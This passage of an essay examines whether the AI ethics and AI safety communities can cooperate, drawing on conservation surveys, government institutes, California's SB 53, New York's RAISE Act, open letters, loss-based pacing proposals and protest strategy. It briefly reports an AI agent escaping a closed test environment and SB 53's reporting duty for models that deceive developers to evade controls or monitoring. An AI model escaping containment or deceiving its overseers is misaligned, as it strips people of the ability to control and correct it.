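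Both teams compared stories about harms rather than names for the field, so their results can't show whether the British government changed public expectations when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. To test that, researchers could give everyone the same description of an institute, randomly vary the name, and ask which harms people expect it to work on. They could then ask whether people would support funding it, because a name might change expectations without changing support for funding.

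### A long quarrel in conservation

McLean's study compares AI safety with environmentalism, where people who protect birds and people who worry about rising seas have more in common with each other than with fossil fuel companies. Even so, conservationists have argued repeatedly among themselves about whether to protect nature for its own sake or because people depend on it.

In 2014, Tallis and Lubchenco complained in *A call for inclusive conservation* that this quarrel was stalling progress. They and 238 co-signatories proposed "a unified and diverse conservation ethic" that would accept every reason for protecting nature, whether moral, economic or aesthetic. Someone who loves wetlands and someone who wants flood protection could then both support restoring a wetland. Signing takes little effort, though, and the signatories may have been the people who already found the quarrel least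 important.

*The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher, Holmes and two colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries. It found three separate dimensions of opinion. Respondents widely supported conservation that benefits people and involves them in decisions, and also conservation that follows science and protects nature for its own sake. The third dimension, conservation through capitalism, was more contentious.

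The dimensions were independent, so knowing that someone wants to protect nature for its own sake doesn't help much in predicting whether they also want conservation to help people. The respondents also didn't form distinct clusters. Many conservationists evidently accept both reasons, even though the two are opposing sides in the famous quarrel.

According to the University of Cambridge, conservationists largely shared core aims, such as maintaining ecosystems and reducing the environmental impact of the world's richest people, but were deeply split over whether to put an economic value on nature. This is almost the reverse of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on the underlying reasons.

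Published arguments can also misrepresent a field. *Understanding conservationists' perspectives on the new-conservation debate* (Holmes, Sandbrook and Fisher, 2017) found people who wanted conservation to benefit humans but opposed links with corporations, a position almost absent from the published debate. Bristow and colleagues believe that the AI ethics and AI safety communities likewise include many people whose views differ from those of either side's best-known writers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one area of research.

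The conservation survey's sample was large, but the University of Leeds' *Conservationists share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019) reports that it was skewed towards Europe and North America. This could have affected the balance of opinion, because women and people from Africa and South America leaned more towards people-centred conservation, while men and North Americans tended to favour the science-led approach. A survey of AI researchers that recruited mostly in California and London could have the same weakness.

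Conservationists also share a more obvious subject than the two AI teams do. A forest can be valuable both for its own sake and for the people who live near it, so one project may serve both aims. By contrast, fixing hiring software won't necessarily make any AI system easier to shut down. Even among conservationists, a survey of opinions can't show who cooperates. Two people may want to save the same forest, but if a mining company offers to pay for the work, one may accept the money and the other may leave the project.

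## What governments and campaigns have done

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and campaigners have faced choices about what to sign, pay for or obey, and surveys can't show who will cooperate in such cases. Some agreed on a word without defining it, while others agreed on a number or a single demand.

### One label in official use

As Tasioulas observed, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration gave AI safety a very wide meaning. The governments that signed it, including China and the United States, named fairness, accountability, bias and privacy as matters to address. They also wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, where the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

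The governments promised little beyond studying the risks together and making policies that could differ from country to country. Their promise to study the risks led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose scope has since narrowed, although "safety" is still in the title. The January 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of the AI market. The second edition, from February 2026, concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and gives none of those topics a section. It still covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The shutdown study would fit easily in this edition, but the hiring study would not.

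Britain and the United States, meanwhile, took "safety" out of the names of their institutes.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name from 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| What it dropped | Bias | The wide mandate that Albergotti described, which included privacy and workforce skills |
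| What it kept or added | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse images, research on controlling AI | Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; study of foreign AI systems |

The British institute added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The shutdown team could therefore ask an institute for "security" for funding, but the hiring team could not. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American centre's new name, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre still makes agreements with AI companies to test their models.

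The two institutes now do more similar work, although their names are less similar. Both governments changed course after an election brought in new ministers. It is impossible to say whether a narrower remit would have lasted better, since neither country ran a second institute under another name.

Wang admired President Biden's executive order on AI for keeping the meaning of safety open, but President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months after it was issued. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the order and the British institute among the gains safety advocates made by working quietly with officials, and observes that such gains have proved fragile. A new president might have rescinded a narrower order just as quickly.

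National institutes also cooperate through an international network. In December 2025, the network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name describes the members' shared work of testing models, and each government can decide what the tests are for.

### Laws that need a number

Ministers can leave "safety" undefined in a declaration, but a law must be specific enough for companies to know whether they have broken it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, therefore defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

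The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

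| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as first passed | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | – | January 2027 |

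An accident that killed 70 people would have counted in California but not under New York's first version. Few people would argue that the fifty-first death makes a disaster morally different, but the number is useful because companies, regulators and judges can all apply it, and legislators who disagree about it can bargain. Legislators who fear terrorism and those who fear extinction can also vote for the same threshold.

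SB 53 also requires developers to report some events that hurt nobody. For example, they must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A result from the shutdown team's test would probably not qualify, but the same behaviour in ordinary use might.

Neither law covers hiring software, even if it rejects many women. But a separate Illinois law, also in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment. Its drafters had to define discrimination, but they didn't have to decide whether it is a safety problem. Legislators have dealt with the two teams' concerns in separate statutes, each precise about the harm it covers. This is some evidence that they can write such laws without a common definition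 of safety. It doesn't show that both teams would get equal attention from legislators, since the safety label may help one bill more than another.

### Joint statements and their signatories

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

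The statement's signatories agreed about a danger but did not say what anyone should do about it. Some went on building more powerful systems while others campaigned to stop them, and both groups could say they were acting on the statement. The British summit took place about six months after the statement, but ministers had also seen the release of ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause. No comparable country went through the same year without the statement, so it is impossible to know how much the statement contributed to the summit.

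In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

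The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. Five Nobel laureates, a former president of Ireland and the actor Stephen Fry also signed. The Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* includes a comment from Prince Harry. The number of signatures is unclear, because the Institute gives 71,390 on the statement's own page and 134,015 in its list of open letters.

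The statement's introduction lists several reasons for concern, including the loss of jobs, liberties and dignity, national security risks, and extinction. Bannon and Rice could therefore see that other people were signing for different reasons, which distinguishes the group from a conflationary alliance. A government that adopted the statement's demand would have to decide who measures scientific consensus, how much public support counts as strong, and which training run would produce a superintelligence. Proposals for an international ban address the question of training runs by limiting the computing power that developers may use and tracking the chips that supply it.

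Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organisers' poll agreed with the statement, while 5% supported the status quo. The companies did not stop building AI, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although it also proposed limits.

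#### From one demand to many

The Institute's next major statement was much broader. Its organisers met in New Orleans in January 2026 to draft *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers, companions and workers. The preamble mentions national security, privacy, civil liberties, democracy, childhood, family, faith and community. Few people could object to everything on this list, but it does not give legislators a specific measure to vote on.

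Dawn (2026) reported that the Institute was spending $8 million on advertisements called "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accused the Institute of doomerism that would slow innovation and help China. In the same month, Florida's governor responded to dangerous companion chatbots by telling state agencies to work with the Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI.

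The form is a modest achievement, but it resembles the museum's standardised records more than any of the statements do. An organisation that has long worked on existential risk can use it together with officials who want to protect families. The advertisements are harder to judge because voters in the five states were already feeling AI's effects on the economy, and any later change in their opinions might have come from that experience. If the Institute had chosen the states at random from a longer list, researchers could now compare them with the states it left out.

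### An attempt to agree on a yardstick

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed.

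The signatories gave different reasons in their personal comments. Dawn Song of Meta wrote about AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned the liberties and prosperity of the free world. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a rival argument on the day of the petition that the best safeguard was to give everybody access to powerful AI.

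Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole industry. OpenAI promised to work with other companies on standards "with or without government support". But to coordinate their pace, the companies needed a way to measure it.

#### What perplexity measures

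OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure on 22 November. A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. Testers give it a text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. From these probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, they calculate:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

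perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Pachocki thinks most of what models can do comes from their skill at predicting the next piece, and that later training mainly makes use of that skill.

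OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of roughly 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of roughly 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

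Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor what their models do. Publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors see where it stands, but Pachocki judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. They asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. They said that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not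 say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

#### Anthropic's reply

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards other kinds of training.

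Two of OpenAI's models show that loss does not fully measure capability. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but on a capability index that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference arose after the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, which can make it much better at science or programming without improving the original predictor. Kaplan warned that a limit on the predictor alone might lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

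Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anyone can download to estimate the size of the gap. Among those that reason before they answer, models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best downloadable models, though the uncertainty is large, from 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year on a capability index, a model held at one perplexity would gain about 5. Ivanov concluded that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which it may not. A limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into the stages it doesn't restrict.

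The companies can't yet compare their scores, because each tests its models on its own code. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's and so easier to predict. The advance from GPT-3.5 to models that solve open problems is only 0.23 on OpenAI's scale, so a modest difference between test texts could hide years of progress. A public test text would allow comparison, but developers could train on it. An outside body could keep a secret text and test every company's models with it. Kaplan does propose outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies.

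Pachocki, Altman, Brockman and Kaplan already share much of their goal. OpenAI's leaders want people to stay in control of the future, and Kaplan wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. They still have no common scale, threshold or inspector. As the model of the testing tools showed, trust won't be enough if a company gains by crossing the limit whatever its rivals do. Somebody will have to enforce the limit. The exchange is only weeks old, so it is too early to call it a failure. Even if it succeeded, it would not help the hiring team, because a simple CV-sorting program can discriminate without coming anywhere near the limit.

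### Three ways to build a campaign

Campaigners outside the companies need many supporters because they have no test results to exchange. They disagree about whether to recruit them by adding causes or by keeping to one demand, and some want to avoid a mass movement altogether.

#### Many grievances under one cause

Some advocates argue that the harms of AI have a common source in a few companies that make decisions affecting everyone and answer to nobody. On this view, a campaigner against biased software and one who fears human extinction face the same opponents, and both gain if the public can slow the companies down or hold them to account, even if they disagree about how powerful AI will become.

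Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a practical case for this strategy. "Normies" are people outside the field. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group put existential risk last among its concerns about AI. A pro-industry network of campaign funds reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will attract people. McCoy describes these issues as "symptoms" and unaccountable investors and executives as the disease.

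John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". He has in mind an Ohio family where the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a teenager spends hours with a chatbot and a data centre is going up behind the school.

People who share an opponent may still want different things from it. The father might be satisfied if his firm promised not to replace him, but that would do nothing about superintelligence. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides can't even agree on how much water data centres use, and feared that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm such an alliance.

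Campaigners can sometimes write several concerns into one measure. In the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one worry was that a moratorium on data centres would ignore people who fear extinction and omit measures they need, such as export controls. A commenter replied with a summary of the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders' website, which says the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect workers and the environment and to protect humanity from existential risks. Each group gets a clause but must also accept the others', and a legislator who dislikes any clause has a reason to vote against the bill.

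The climate movement is the usual model for this strategy, since it tied local grievances such as traffic fumes to a global danger. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the many climate groups work well together because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing global warming. This is evidence that a shared aim helps, and it comes from someone sympathetic to mass campaigns. Rogers wondered whether groups concerned with AI could ever agree on such a goal. AI campaigners also have no equivalent of global temperature, which everyone can measure.

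#### A single demand for people of every view

*Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommends a coalition with one demand, a ban on superintelligence. Some activists had suggested a simpler campaign against AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons. The page rejects this because it would drive away everyone who likes AI art or thinks armies need drones. It says people who care about those issues should work on them, but "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

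The page draws on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as a terrible threat but both treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, without settling their disagreement about communism. The comparison supports the idea that enemies can share a specific demand. It is less useful for showing how to win such a demand, because both governments already knew they could start a nuclear war, while today's campaigners have to persuade governments that the danger exists.

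PauseAI US follows a similar rule. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any concern about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. The hiring team could join if it wanted a pause, for whatever reason. If it wanted audits of hiring software and no pause, it would have to campaign elsewhere. A coalition that requires agreement on policy but not on motives can therefore have a broad membership while doing nothing about most of its members' other concerns.

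#### Doubts about a mass movement

In September 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that mass campaigning would probably do more harm than good. Leicht points out that useful policies keep changing with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on computing power for training, its demand would already have been unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but supporters of a mass movement may see that as betrayal.

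Leicht gives the example of Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people who supported one policy for very different reasons, and won. The campaign could not then move those supporters to another cause, as the UK Independence Party's weak results in later years suggest. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people die, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so a movement to reduce it has no agreed way to tell when it should change its demand.

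Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Hostility to technology companies, fears about jobs and worries about discrimination are all more popular than arguments about loss of control, and would gradually determine the movement's demands. This is the overload objection applied to campaigns. A visible effort to organise the public could even discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks public opposition impressed them because it looked genuine. If wealthy donors had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it.

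Leicht instead prefers a mixture of small organisations that each speak for one group on one issue, such as artists on copyright. Leicht's example is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on laws against sexual images of children. This proposal is also pluralist, although Leicht opposes a broad movement. It keeps the causes apart so that a mistake by one group does less harm to the others. A narrow group can also broaden its work, as Encode did when it sponsored SB 53.

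McCoy answers that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the constituencies that organise will shape them. Experts who avoid the public may lose the vote even if they keep a good reputation. Leicht's warnings and McCoy's are both predictions, and the campaigns are too recent to have confirmed either.

#### A march in London

A march in London on 28 February 2026 is the closest thing to a test of cooperation between the two communities. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the harm AI is already doing, and other grassroots organisations. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their one formal demand, according to PauseAI (2026), was that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI.

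Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimates peak attendance at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. *One Year of PauseAI UK* calls the event a great success for coalition-building between "historically opposed" groups and says the two organisations were present in equal numbers.

If that is right, PauseAI brought up to 150 people, still several times as many as the summer before, so the people its partner brought can't account for all of the growth. The partnership may have encouraged PauseAI's own supporters to come, or they may have become more worried about AI over those months. Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by holding similar marches in several cities, some with a partner and some without.

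Five months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though nothing connects his signature with the march. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down, a weaker demand than the marchers' call for a pause.
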